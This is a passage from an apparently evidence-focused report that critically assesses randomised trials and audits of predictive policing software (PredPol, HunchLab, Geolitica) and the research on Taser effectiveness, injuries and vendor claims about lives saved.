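According to the crime totals in the article, the three divisions recorded 1,938 target crimes on the days randomly assigned to the software. At the daily rates recorded on the analysts' days, they would have had about 1,958. The software's total was about 1% lower, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a 7% fall to a 5% rise. The software may have outperformed the analysts by a few per cent, particularly if the effects of patrols carried over from one day to the next and blurred the comparison, but the trial did not demonstrate an advantage.

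Others have nevertheless described the result as showing that the software outperformed the analysts. CrimeSolutions presents the 7.4% figure as a comparison with patrols based on analysts' predictions. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a university database of policing research, rates the study "Very Rigorous" and the practice "Effective". The study's design was rigorous, but the 7.4% estimate did not use the study's random assignment.

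Two of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol. The article discloses that they and three of the others held stock in the company. The remaining two worked for the LAPD and Kent Police, so none of the seven was independent of both the seller and the police forces in the trial. The researchers did blind the officers and publish enough data for readers to check the headline figure. Their financial projection is less helpful because it again compares the software with no patrol. It puts the software's savings at $17.3 million a year across Los Angeles, but by the same method the analysts' maps would have saved $8.2 million.

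### Shreveport compares predictions with ordinary hot spots

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a randomised trial in 2012 that addressed the practical question more directly. They built their own prediction model instead of buying PredPol. Each month it estimated the chance of a property crime in every 400-by-400-foot square, using past crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. Three randomly chosen districts sent overtime patrols to the high-risk squares, while three similar districts sent theirs to places where crimes had recently clustered.

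Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, with federal funding. Compared with the same seven months of the previous year, property crime fell by about 40 incidents per district with predictions and 24 per district without them. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so it could easily be due to chance. The evaluators calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more.

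The districts also didn't follow the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant for agreeing on tactics, and the hours devoted to the project fell by more than 60%. In two districts under one commander, crime fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts in the first four months, but the difference later disappeared. RAND's evaluators warn that this result came from an exploratory analysis with many tests, and that crime in the two groups had diverged by similar amounts in earlier years.

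Some officers who saw newly issued maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. The predictions barely changed from month to month, as in Los Angeles. Officers valued the extra time to talk to residents and collect information more than they valued the maps. If the officers were right, the same patrols might have worked as well with an ordinary crime map.

### Philadelphia adds a patrol car

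*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested how police should act on crime predictions. It used HunchLab, a rival to PredPol that also considered factors such as household income, bus stops and the day of the week. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the Philadelphia company that made HunchLab, but three worked for the city's police, one of them as a deputy commissioner.

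The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, the only change was that officers heard about the predicted squares at the start of their shift. Two other groups also had a car dedicated to the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The fourth group, used for comparison, had no access to the software. The property crime phase lasted three months in the summer of 2015, and a separate phase for violent crime followed that winter.

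With marked cars, property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower than in the comparison districts, but the 95% interval ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. The other two groups showed no sign of a benefit. On the project's website, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe puts the reduction at about three crimes per district in three months and writes that the marked cars appeared to be effective against some property crime. That is plausible, but the interval is too wide to support it.

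Violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars than without, but the study areas in the five comparison districts had only 24 violent crimes in total over three months. We can't conclude much from either result.

The table compares the three trials. The Los Angeles and Shreveport intervals are approximate calculations from the published figures.

| City | Tested | Compared with | Difference in crime | 95% interval |
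|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Patrols using the software's map | Patrols using an analyst's map | 1% lower | 7% fall to 5% rise |
| Shreveport | Overtime patrols in predicted squares | Overtime patrols in ordinary hot spots | 5% lower | 36% fall to 27% rise |
| Philadelphia | Marked car in predicted squares | Usual policing without software | 31% lower | 73% fall to 78% rise |

The largest estimate comes from Philadelphia, but it combines the effect of the software with that of an extra marked car. Earlier trials had found that concentrating police in crime hot spots reduces crime, so the car might have reduced crime as much if an experienced sergeant had picked the squares. A city deciding whether to buy the software needs a comparison like those in Los Angeles and Shreveport, where both groups had patrols and only the maps differed.

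The experiment also made HunchLab's task harder than normal. The software had to mark three squares in every district, however little crime the district had, and it varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained of boredom. In the comparison districts, its squares and the areas next to them covered about 7% of the land but still had 14% of property crimes. Ratcliffe's team later considered four ways of redesigning the trial and concluded that only larger patrol areas would give it acceptable statistical power, but software that predicts crime across larger areas would be a different product from software marketed as pinpointing it to a single block.

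### Patrols that lasted less than a minute

Los Angeles later made PredPol available throughout the department, where officers used it for car theft and theft from vehicles. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined whether it had worked. Recorded patrol time in PredPol squares rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018, while vehicle crime fell by 3%. Without a comparison group, those figures are weak evidence of what caused the decline.

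The patrol times were unreliable. The department kept two sets of records, one based largely on codes that officers entered and the other on vehicle locations. For the Devonshire area, the first showed 3,877 hours in a year and the second 901. For the Harbor area, the figures were 9 and 373 hours. Some squares contained police buildings, so cars parked there could count as patrols. The inspector general's office gave up on a more detailed analysis of patrol time and crime.

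The vehicle records for January 2019 show 24,247 visits to PredPol squares. About 74% lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. In the randomised trial, officers stayed for an average of 20 minutes. Even if the trial had proved that PredPol worked, its result would not have applied to officers who were mostly driving through.

The department's leaders announced changes to the programme seven months after the review, though Chief Michel Moore defended location-based strategies (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on its budget.

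### The Plainfield audit

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. That year, reporters published an investigation based on millions of its predictions, which they had found through a link on the LAPD's website. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that only one of the 38 police departments in the analysis supplied more than a few days of records showing when officers had been in the predicted squares. That department, in Plainfield, New Jersey, was the subject of The Markup's 2023 audit.

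The auditors needed the patrol records because, when no crime was reported in a predicted square, the software may have been wrong or an officer may have scared off the offender. They therefore excluded the 129 predictions for which police had visited the square during the relevant shift, leaving 23,631 predictions from February 25 to December 18, 2018. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type in the square during the shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged the squares from 500 to 600 feet a side, which increased their area by 44%.

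The Markup found that fewer than 100 of the Geolitica predictions it analyzed matched a crime, a hit rate of under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The Markup sent Geolitica its results and methods before publication, but the company did not respond. Geolitica had previously told the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime".

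Captain David Guarino of Plainfield's police said he didn't believe the department had used the software much, if at all, and officials attributed the recorded visits to coincidence. But Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the software's squares and that a restaurant robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted location. Guarino told The Markup he didn't know of the incident. The sergeant, who retired in 2018, could not be reached. Plainfield had paid $20,500 for the first year and agreed to pay $15,500 for an extension.

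If officers did ignore the predictions, the audit is a fair test of accuracy, much like the trials in Kent, where nobody patrolled the squares either. For the same reason, it can't show whether patrolling the predicted areas would have reduced crime.

### What a hit rate of half a per cent means

Hit rates depend heavily on how many predictions the software makes, so a rate below 1% does not by itself show that the software predicts poorly. Plainfield received about 80 predictions a day and had only 336 crimes of the predicted types in ten months, or about one a day. Even if each of those crimes had fallen in exactly one predicted square, the hit rate would have been only 1.4%. In the Los Angeles trial, software that beat the human analyst had a hit rate of no more than 1%.

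A more useful test compares how many crimes the squares caught with how many they would have caught by chance. The Markup suggests that Geolitica did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" but doesn't calculate the result expected by chance. That can be roughly estimated from the share of the city the squares covered. Plainfield is about six square miles, and at any moment the enlarged squares for robbery and assault covered about 2% of it, while those for burglary covered a little over 3%.

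| Crime type | Reported crimes | Expected in randomly placed squares | Found in Geolitica's squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 139 | 3 | 20 |
| Burglary | 116 | 4 | 8 |

Geolitica's software correctly predicted about seven times as many robberies and assaults as choosing squares at random would have, which is much better than The Markup's comparison implies. For burglary, it predicted about twice as many, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

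Random squares are a very low standard, however, because crime is concentrated in a few places. One study in Seattle found that half of reported crime happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. In Maidstone, a simple map of the past week's crimes caught about 50 times as much crime as expected for the area it covered. Software that beats random squares by a factor of seven could therefore still do worse than a basic hotspot map.

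Nobody has published that comparison for Plainfield, but it would not be hard to do. The Markup released its data and code, so a researcher could rank the city's squares by crimes in the first five months and compare that ranking with Geolitica's predictions for the rest of the year. Unreported crimes would matter less than they do for the hit rate, since they would be missing from both maps' results. If the ranking predicted as many crimes as Geolitica did, Plainfield would have paid for predictions it could have matched using its own crime records.

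### When patrols create the data

Prediction software may also distort the records it learns from, which is known as the *feedback problem*. Suppose two squares of a city each have ten crimes a month, and residents report five in each. The software happens to send officers to the first square, where they discover two more. The records now show seven crimes in the first square and five in the second, so the software sends officers to the first square again. The first square's count stays higher each month because police are there to see crimes, and no one could tell from the records that both squares have the same amount of crime.

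Patrols could have the opposite effect if they deter crime. Recorded crime in the square would then fall, and the software would send officers elsewhere. PredPol's formula can't distinguish between these possibilities because it has no term for police activity. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future models include patrol times and locations.

The best-known evidence for the feedback problem is a 2016 simulation by the statistician Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. It repeatedly selected neighbourhoods with many Black and low-income residents, where police had already recorded most drug crime, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would increase recorded crime by 20% in the map squares the algorithm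 selected, it rated those squares as increasingly likely to have the most crime.

PredPol's developers replied that their product relied on crimes that victims report and did not use drug offences or arrests. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a National Academies workshop record, includes law professor Andrew Ferguson's point that the type of crime data affects what such tools produce. Victims usually report car theft whether or not an officer is nearby, so the developers' reply is convincing for car theft in Los Angeles. It is less convincing for Plainfield, where the software also predicted assaults and gun crime, and the crime reports didn't show whether an officer or a resident had made them.

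The developers also compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial. According to the inspector general's office, they found more arrests in the places the software chose, apparently because those places had more crime, and no significant difference in the proportion of minority residents among those arrested. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts in that respect. The comparison doesn't test for feedback, because the software learned from crimes recorded both on days when it chose the places and on days when the analysts did.

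Evidence from actual patrols suggests the feedback loop may have been weak. In 11 departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup found similar arrest rates in the predicted areas whether or not Geolitica had made a prediction that day. Officers who drive through a square in 30 seconds, or never visit it, will not find many more crimes. Such limited patrols help defend the software against the feedback-loop criticism, but they are also a reason to doubt that it reduced crime.

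Predictions can fall unevenly on neighbourhoods even without feedback from patrols to crime records. Across the 38 jurisdictions, Geolitica's predictions disproportionately directed officers to areas with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Those areas may have more crime, and federal surveys have found that victims there are also more likely to report it. A department could distinguish these explanations from feedback by randomly choosing which predicted squares to patrol, then comparing later reports from officers with those from residents. If only the officers' reports rose, the patrols would be changing the records rather than the amount of crime.

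### Lists of people

Some police departments have tried to predict which people, rather than which places, will be involved in violence. In 2013, Chicago police piloted a list of 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of being shot or killed, mainly because police had arrested them alongside people who later became homicide victims. Commanders were supposed to arrange preventive contact but got little guidance on what to do.

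Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, who also evaluated the Shreveport trial, compared people on Chicago's list with similar people who were not on it. In their 2016 study, people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that police may have used the list to find suspects. The study was a quasi-experiment, so unmeasured differences between the groups could have contributed to the results. Chicago's police objected that the study covered an early version of a model they had since improved. The city later abandoned the list.

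Wrongly flagging a person can expose them to repeated police attention, whereas wrongly flagging a square on a map wastes some of an officer's time, though residents may also face unnecessary stops. Feedback is also easier to see in a list of people. Until the LAPD suspended its programme for "chronic offenders", analysts gave people points for gang membership, violent crimes and guns, plus one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. A stop could therefore raise a person's score and lead to more stops. The inspector general's office found that most people on the list had few, if any, recorded contacts with police as a result of being on it, but it supported the department's plan to stop counting contacts towards the score.

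Since February 2025, European Union law has banned police from assessing a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover predictions about places.

### What replaced PredPol

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired its engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it would use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had not bought the code that predicted crime. The Los Angeles trial and the Plainfield audit therefore evaluated a model that SoundThinking says it doesn't use.

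Geolitica itself had been moving away from prediction. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic daily patrol guidance. San Ramon chose the cheapest. The other levels offered tools such as maps of where officers had already been, which would have helped Los Angeles measure its patrols. By 2024, Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* described the enthusiasm for predictive policing as over.

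Predictive policing has continued under other names. In 2025 SoundThinking marketed ResourceRouter as a way to direct patrols and community violence-prevention workers to where they would have the most impact. That promise is vaguer than PredPol's double-digit reductions and harder to test. That August, the British government announced £4 million for work on a map that would predict where crime will happen in England and Wales by 2030.

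The randomised trial most closely linked to ResourceRouter is the Philadelphia experiment, which tested HunchLab in 2015. SoundThinking bought HunchLab in 2018 and renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. The experiment placed restrictions on HunchLab that reduced its accuracy, and did not compare it with an ordinary hotspot map. A police department considering ResourceRouter could make that comparison before paying for patrols by getting several months of predictions from SoundThinking and withholding them from officers. It would then count how many crimes occurred in the predicted areas and how many occurred in the hotspots on a map of the previous year's crime reports.

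## Tasers, injuries and deaths

A Taser reduces harm when officers use it instead of something more dangerous, such as a baton or a gun, but adds harm when they use it on someone they could have persuaded to cooperate. Axon claims that its Tasers reliably stop people, have saved hundreds of thousands of lives and are safe. Several studies support the company's claims about injuries. But police records show lower success rates than Axon has advertised, and its figure for lives saved appears to be based on 23 incidents in Dallas.

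### Why the darts must land a foot apart

A Taser, the best-known type of *conducted energy weapon*, fires two barbed darts on thin wires. If both darts reach the skin, or come within about an inch of it, electrical pulses flow between them through the body and make the muscles contract. If one dart misses, catches in a loose coat or comes out, no current flows. Officers can also press the handset against a person, which causes pain but doesn't lock the muscles.

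The darts also have to land far enough apart to affect enough muscle. *When Tasers Fail* (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019), an APM Reports investigation, reports that Axon once said four inches was enough, later said 9 to 12, and now recommends at least 12. On most models the darts fly apart at a fixed angle θ, so the gap grows with distance and is roughly *d* × tan θ for a target at distance *d*. The table applies this formula at five feet. The charges come from *Highly-charged debate* (Thompson, 2019), an article in the British trade magazine Police Professional.

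| Model | Released | Angle | Charge per pulse (microcoulombs) | Gap at five feet | Shortest reliable distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X26 | 2003 | 8° | 100 | 8 inches | 7 feet |
| X2 | 2011 | 7° | 63 | 7 inches | 9 feet |
| X26P | 2013 | 8° | 63 | 8 inches | 7 feet |
| Taser 7 | 2018 | 12° | 63 | 13 inches | 4 feet |

Officers usually fire from a shorter distance than the older models need. In New York and Fort Worth, about 75% of shots came from seven feet or less. Tasers made before Axon existed had a 12-degree angle between the probes, and a Canadian police sergeant argued in 2000 that this angle suited real encounters better. Axon listed his study in its research index but didn't adopt the angle until 2018.

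### Three ways to count a success

Company officials have said at different times that Tasers work 86%, 94% and 97% of the time in the field. In 2015 chief executive Rick Smith put the figure at 80 to 95%. APM Reports asked police in the 20 largest American cities for their records, and 12 departments sent usable data on more than 30,000 uses. Officers rated the weapon effective in 55% of uses in Indianapolis, 57% in Los Angeles, 77% in New York and just under 80% in El Paso, the highest rate. Seven of the 12 departments reported rates below 70%.

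These rates can't be used to rank the cities, because departments count differently. If an officer fires three times and only the third shot works, Los Angeles records one success in three and New York records one in one. Axon objects that most of the records also leave out people who gave up at the sight of the weapon. That group can be large. In Britain, according to Thompson, officers don't fire in 83% of the incidents in which they use a Taser.

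Suppose officers in Harwick, the invented city used earlier, draw Tasers in 100 incidents. In 83 they only display the weapon. In the other 17 they pull the trigger 30 times in total and subdue 12 people.

| What counts as one use | Successes | Success rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger pull | 12 of 30 | 40% | How often a single shot stops someone |
| An incident with firing | 12 of 17 | 71% | How often firing ends the struggle, after however many shots |
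| Any incident with a Taser drawn | 95 of 100 | 95% | How often an encounter ends without a failed Taser |

An officer facing a man with a knife needs to know the first or second rate. The third matters too, because a person who surrenders at the sight of a Taser is not hurt. But it counts every surrender as an effect of the weapon, including surrenders by people who would have obeyed a spoken order. Axon's reporting form, described in its *TASER Research Evaluation and Data (TREND) User Guide*, puts displays in a category called "Show of Force/TASER De-escalation", as if showing force and de-escalating were the same. Axon's objection also changes the original claim. Smith said that Tasers subdued people 80 to 95% of the time, and marketing materials described how reliably they incapacitate people, which a Taser that is only displayed does not do.

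Some field evidence matches the company's range. Axon's *How Safe Are TASER Weapons?* cites an analysis of 504 incidents in one large agency, where Tasers were effective 90.2% of the time and pepper spray 73.8%. The Taser rate may reflect how that agency defined effectiveness and which suspects its officers faced, and none of the 12 departments in APM Reports' data came close to it.

### The fall after newer models arrived

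In 2009 Axon began releasing models with about half the charge of the X26. In New York, Los Angeles and Houston, the share of uses that officers rated effective was 6 to 7 percentage points lower for the new X2 and X26P than for the earlier weapons. Houston's rate fell from 75% to 69% (Gilbert, 2019, *Taser maker settles lawsuit with cop who claimed the weapon was underpowered*). Failures there rose by about a quarter, from 25 to 31 in every 100 uses.

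*How we did it* (Hing, 2019) describes how reporters tested whether other factors in the records, such as an officer's rank or the suspect's age, could account for the fall. They also allowed for shots in the same incident being related. The difference remained in all three cities. They sensibly dropped Fort Worth from the comparison because its police had added a "limited" effectiveness category at about the time they changed models. A fourth city, Charlotte, also had a lower rate with the newer weapons, but chance could explain it.

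This still compares earlier uses with later ones, and other things changed in between. In 2015 Los Angeles ordered nearly all patrol officers to carry an X26P, so less practised officers may have begun firing Tasers just as the model changed. Similar declines in three cities make a local coincidence less likely. The narrower dart angle can't explain the decline in Los Angeles, because the X26P kept the X26's angle. The lower charge might explain it, though Axon points out that the length and frequency of the pulses also affect the muscles.

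Axon says its tests found the old and new models equally effective. In the only public study comparing them, by the company's medical director, four volunteers each received two shocks while trying to attack with a rubber knife. His other comparisons bring the total to about 150 people. Tests of that size could easily miss a difference of six percentage points, and volunteers in a laboratory don't wear winter coats or struggle at arm's length. The Houston officer who blamed the lower charge for her injuries settled her lawsuit for $25,000 before trial, so no jury weighed the two sets of evidence.

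### Shootings after a failed Taser

APM Reports also searched police files, news reports and a Washington Post database of fatal police shootings for cases in which a Taser had failed first. It found 258 between 2015 and 2017, about one in twelve fatal police shootings in those years. Williams, Reinhard and Oriola (2022), in *Fatal officer involved shootings following the use of TASER conducted energy weapons*, counted 1,349 such deaths in the United States from 1985 to 2020. They also found 14 incidents since 2004 in which suspects shot and killed officers after a Taser failed.

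Neither count shows how many people died because police had Tasers. Without a Taser, an officer facing someone with a knife might have fired a gun sooner. The counts also leave out every encounter in which a Taser worked and nobody drew a gun, so they can't be compared with the number of lives saved.

In some cases, though, the Taser probably helped cause the shooting. Gilbert and colleagues describe how police in Burlington, Vermont, cornered Phil Grenon, a 76-year-old man with mental illness who was standing silently in his shower, holding two knives. They planned to stun him and pin him with shields. An officer fired an X2 from three or four feet, less than half the distance it needs to work reliably. Grenon screamed, pulled out the darts and came at the officers, and one shot him dead. The police chief later said he wouldn't choose that plan again. In 106 of the 258 cases, the person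 became more violent after the shock, but some of these people would have attacked anyway.

### Where the 300,000 lives come from

Axon's tally of lives saved was about 160,000 in 2015, according to The Intercept (2015), and more than 245,000 in November 2020. The figure rose to 290,000 in Axon's later *Usage Statistics*, and the company now says more than 300,000. Williams and colleagues note that no independent database exists to confirm or contradict the tally.

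The company's safety white paper gives no formula for the total, but it reports 5,618,407 uses in the field and cites a Dallas study in which 5.4% of uses prevented lethal force. Multiplying these two numbers produces the total, 303,394. The 2020 tally fits the same ratio, since Axon claimed about 4.5 million uses at the time.

The 5.4% comes from *Conductive electrical devices* (Eastman, Metzger and colleagues), a study of 426 consecutive Taser uses by Dallas police between November 2004 and January 2006. In 23 of them, the Taser "was deemed to have clearly prevented the use of lethal force". A third of the uses were against people evading or resisting arrest, and only 29 interrupted an assault on an officer or other public servant.

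Even if all 23 judgements were right, the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6% to 8.0%, which would put the worldwide total between about 200,000 and 450,000. That range assumes Dallas in 2005 represents every place and year in which police have used Tasers. Police in more than 80 countries now use them, including Britain, where most officers carry no gun and so could not have fired one instead.

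The larger difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the Taser. Axon's *Transforming Public Safety with Technology* counts a life as saved each time an officer could justifiably have used lethal force but calmed the situation with a Taser. But officers often don't shoot when the law would let them. Axon (2024) describes an officer who used a Taser 10 on a woman walking quickly towards him with a knife. The company writes that lethal force would have been justified but that he was determined to avoid it. A trainee beside him stood ready to shoot, so the Taser may well have saved the woman's life. It's also possible that the officer would have backed away behind a car, but Axon's definition counts a life saved in either case.

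People also survive being shot at. In Chicago, police recorded an injury to the suspect in only 58% of incidents in which they used a gun. Axon partly accounts for this by describing its total as people saved from "death or serious bodily injury", but the heading above the number is "lives saved".

The tally implies that Tasers have a very large effect. It grew by about 17,000 a year between 2015 and 2020, while American police shot dead a little over 1,000 people a year. If only a third of those 17,000 people were in the United States, and half of that third would have died, American police would have killed almost four times as many people without Tasers. An effect near that size should be easy to see when a city issues Tasers to its officers.

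### What happened to gun use in Chicago

In March 2010, Chicago's police department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers. Until then, only sergeants and field training officers had them. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, a quasi-experiment, Ba and Grogger (2018) used the sergeants and trainers, who had Tasers throughout, as the comparison group. They obtained records of 36,112 uses of force from 2005 to 2015, including 733 that involved firearms.

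Before 2010, patrol officers may have called a sergeant to a scene because he had a Taser, which would have inflated the comparison group's early figures. To avoid this spillover, the economists used only incidents that sergeants or trainers had handled without patrol officers. They also split the later period at September 2012, when the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers with more material on health risks and legal liability.

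The table gives the estimated changes for patrol officers relative to the comparison group, per 100 officers per month. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Patrol officers' rate before | Change, March 2010 to August 2012 (95% interval) | Change, September 2012 to 2015 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taser incidents | 0.02 | +0.52 (+0.39 to +0.65) | +0.51 (+0.39 to +0.63) |
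| Firearm incidents | 0.05 | +0.021 (−0.008 to +0.050) | −0.016 (−0.043 to +0.011) |
| All uses of force | 2.59 | +0.28 (−0.05 to +0.61) | −0.38 (−0.68 to −0.08) |
| Injuries to officers | 0.83 | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.13) |
| Injuries to suspects | 0.68 | +0.07 (−0.04 to +0.18) | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.02) |

These figures allow a rough test of Axon's ratio. If 5.4% of Taser uses replace lethal force, 0.52 extra Taser incidents should have led to about 0.028 fewer firearm incidents, a cut of more than half. The first period's interval excludes a fall that large. The second period's interval includes it, along with no change and a small increase. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) again found no decrease in gun use. Chicago's data therefore count against Axon's ratio in the first two and a half years but don't rule out a worthwhile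 reduction after the retraining.

The estimated fall in total force after 2012 is less reliable than it appears because it reflects a rise in the comparison group, sergeants and trainers, whose rate went from 1.62 to 2.03 incidents per 100 officers a month. Patrol officers used force about as often as before 2010, at 2.63 incidents. By then, sergeants and trainers were using Tasers less and other intermediate force more, perhaps because the retraining had changed their habits too.

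Other research is more favourable to Axon. In one training exercise, researchers randomly gave Tasers to 32 of 64 officers and put all 64 through a scenario with potentially lethal resistance. Seven officers with Tasers used their guns, compared with 17 of those without. The exercise shows that officers who have a Taser will often choose it over their gun, at least in training, where nobody can die.

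Axon's white paper also describes a study of a 2016 federal court ruling that restricted Taser use in the states of the Fourth Circuit, on the east coast. Police shootings there rose by an estimated 2.9 a month afterwards, while they fell by 4.2 a month in the comparison states. Because a court imposed the change, departments didn't choose whether to adopt it, which strengthens the study. But shootings changed by more in the comparison states, which had no ruling, so something other than Taser policy was affecting the numbers. A third study found fewer fatal shootings in agencies with looser Taser policies, though those agencies may differ in many other ways. None of these studies supports the claim in *TASER Officer Safety Programs* (2007), a company brochure, that Tasers cut deadly force "by up to 78%", since "up to" lets the seller quote the best result it can find.

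### London officers who carried Tasers used more force

Barak Ariel, who led the Rialto camera trial, also ran a randomised trial of Tasers with the City of London Police, the small force that covers the capital's financial district. From June 2016 to June 2017, the researchers randomly assigned an officer carrying a Taser to 400 frontline shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one. The University of Cambridge reported that Taser carriers used force 48% more often than officers on the comparison shifts, and that colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts as the carriers used it 19% more often. Force here includes handcuffing and restraint. Officers drew a Taser nine times in the year and fired it twice.

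The researchers attribute the increase to a "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive and officers respond in kind. They suggest hiding the Taser from view. Another explanation is that the officers carrying Tasers went to the more dangerous calls. Random assignment decided which shifts had a Taser, but not which officer on the shift answered a report of a fight. The increase for all officers together is therefore a better guide, and Ariel, Lawes and colleagues put it at 23% in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*. Sending the officer with the Taser instead of a colleague can't change that total, although having a Taser might still have led the whole shift to take on more trouble.

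The trial recorded six assaults on officers during Taser shifts and three during the others. The researchers call the doubling significant, but with so few assaults, the true rate on Taser shifts could be anywhere from half to eight times the rate on other shifts. The Police Federation, which represents officers, made a similar objection in a complaint published by PoliticsHome, saying the City is a small force with an unusual job. Complaints about officers were lower on Taser shifts and injuries to suspects didn't rise, so the extra force may have been mostly minor. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that the mere presence of a Taser reliably calms people, which Axon relies on when it counts displays as successes.

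### Fewer injuries per incident, perhaps not fewer injuries

Axon says that 99.75% of Taser uses cause no serious injury. The figure comes from *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons used by law enforcement* (2009), in which the physician William Bozeman and colleagues tracked 1,201 consecutive field uses against criminal suspects. The US Justice Department paid for the research, and field uses are far more relevant than tests on volunteers. The remaining 0.25% was three people. Axon seems to have estimated lives saved by multiplying a share of uses by its total of 5.6 million, and the same method would give about 14,000 serious injuries.

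Whether that is good or bad depends on what officers would have done instead. *The effect of less-lethal weapons on injuries in police use-of-force events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) compared 24,380 uses of force in 12 police departments. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of injury to a suspect were 65% lower when officers used a Taser and 69% lower when they used pepper spray. The risk of injury falls by somewhat less than the odds. If 40% of suspects would otherwise have been injured, about 19% would be injured when officers used a Taser. The study found no link between Tasers and injuries to officers.

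The study's size makes chance an unlikely explanation, but officers choose their weapon to suit the situation. They may fire a Taser at someone standing a few feet away and use their hands on someone already fighting them, who is more likely to get hurt whichever the officers use. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if they are in the records.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an injury. A Taser dart that works as intended leaves a puncture wound. Ba and Grogger cite one study in which 81% of people hit by a Taser were injured if punctures counted and 32% if they didn't. This choice can determine whether Tasers appear to raise or lower the injury rate. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025), in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, reviewed real-life police data and found risk ratios from 0.13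 to 13.75, meaning that Tasers carried about an eighth of the injury risk of another kind of force in one comparison and almost 14 times the risk in another. An average across such different comparisons would tell readers little.

The number of injuries can also rise while the injury rate per incident falls. Suppose a department uses force 1,000 times a year and injures 300 suspects. With Tasers the rate falls from 30% to 25%, but officers now use force 1,300 times because it has become easier, and they injure 325. Something like this may have happened at the Washington State Patrol, which recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after. However, a before-and-after comparison can't show that Tasers caused the increase.

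In Chicago's data, injuries to officers fell by about a quarter after the retraining. Estimated injuries to suspects rose slightly and then fell slightly, but neither estimate is distinguishable from no change. The interval for the later estimate runs from 27% fewer injured suspects to 2% more, so a useful benefit remains possible.

### Cardiac arrest and deaths in custody

By 2019 Axon accepted that 24 people had died through Taser use, 18 from falls and six from fires started by the electricity. It denied that the shock itself had ever killed anyone and blamed other deaths on drugs, heart disease or other force. Thompson reports that coroners had attributed more than 150 deaths worldwide to Tasers. Longreads, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that more than 1,000 people died after police used a Taser on them. Axon objects that such totals imply the weapon caused every death,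 which is a fair criticism because many of these people had also taken drugs or struggled with officers.

*Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure*, a systematic review published in 2021, notes that an autopsy listed the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in 163 of the Reuters cases. The review found that studies rarely identify a Taser as the sole cause of death. Deaths in which it may have contributed typically involved long or repeated shocks combined with drug use or heart disease. The reviewers conclude that the evidence does not establish either that the weapon directly harms vulnerable people or that it is safe to use on them.

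In a 2014 article, the cardiologist Douglas Zipes argued that the X26 can cause cardiac arrest when current passing near the heart takes over its rhythm. The journal published a rebuttal alongside it. The article covered only the X26, which had a higher charge than its successors. Axon advised officers in 2009 to avoid aiming at the chest, and it marketed the weaker X2 and X26P as having a "significantly improved safety margin". If a lower charge reduces both the cardiac risk and the weapon's effectiveness, the newer models may be somewhat safer but fail more often.

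Field data are reassuring but too limited to rule out a rare event. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that 178 of Bozeman's 1,201 cases involved darts in the chest, and that none of those people had heart complications. Zero complications in 178 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 60. To rule out a rate of one cardiac arrest per 10,000 chest hits, researchers would need about 30,000 chest hits without a cardiac arrest.

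Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2009), in *Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment to Increase in In-Custody Sudden Deaths*, looked at whole cities instead. They surveyed California police and sheriff's departments, 50 of which provided figures from before and after adopting Tasers. Sudden deaths in custody, excluding shootings, rose from 0.93 per 100,000 arrests in the five years before adoption to 5.96 in the first full year of use, a 6.4-fold increase. In the following four years the rate dropped to 1.44, which was not significantly different from the rate before adoption.

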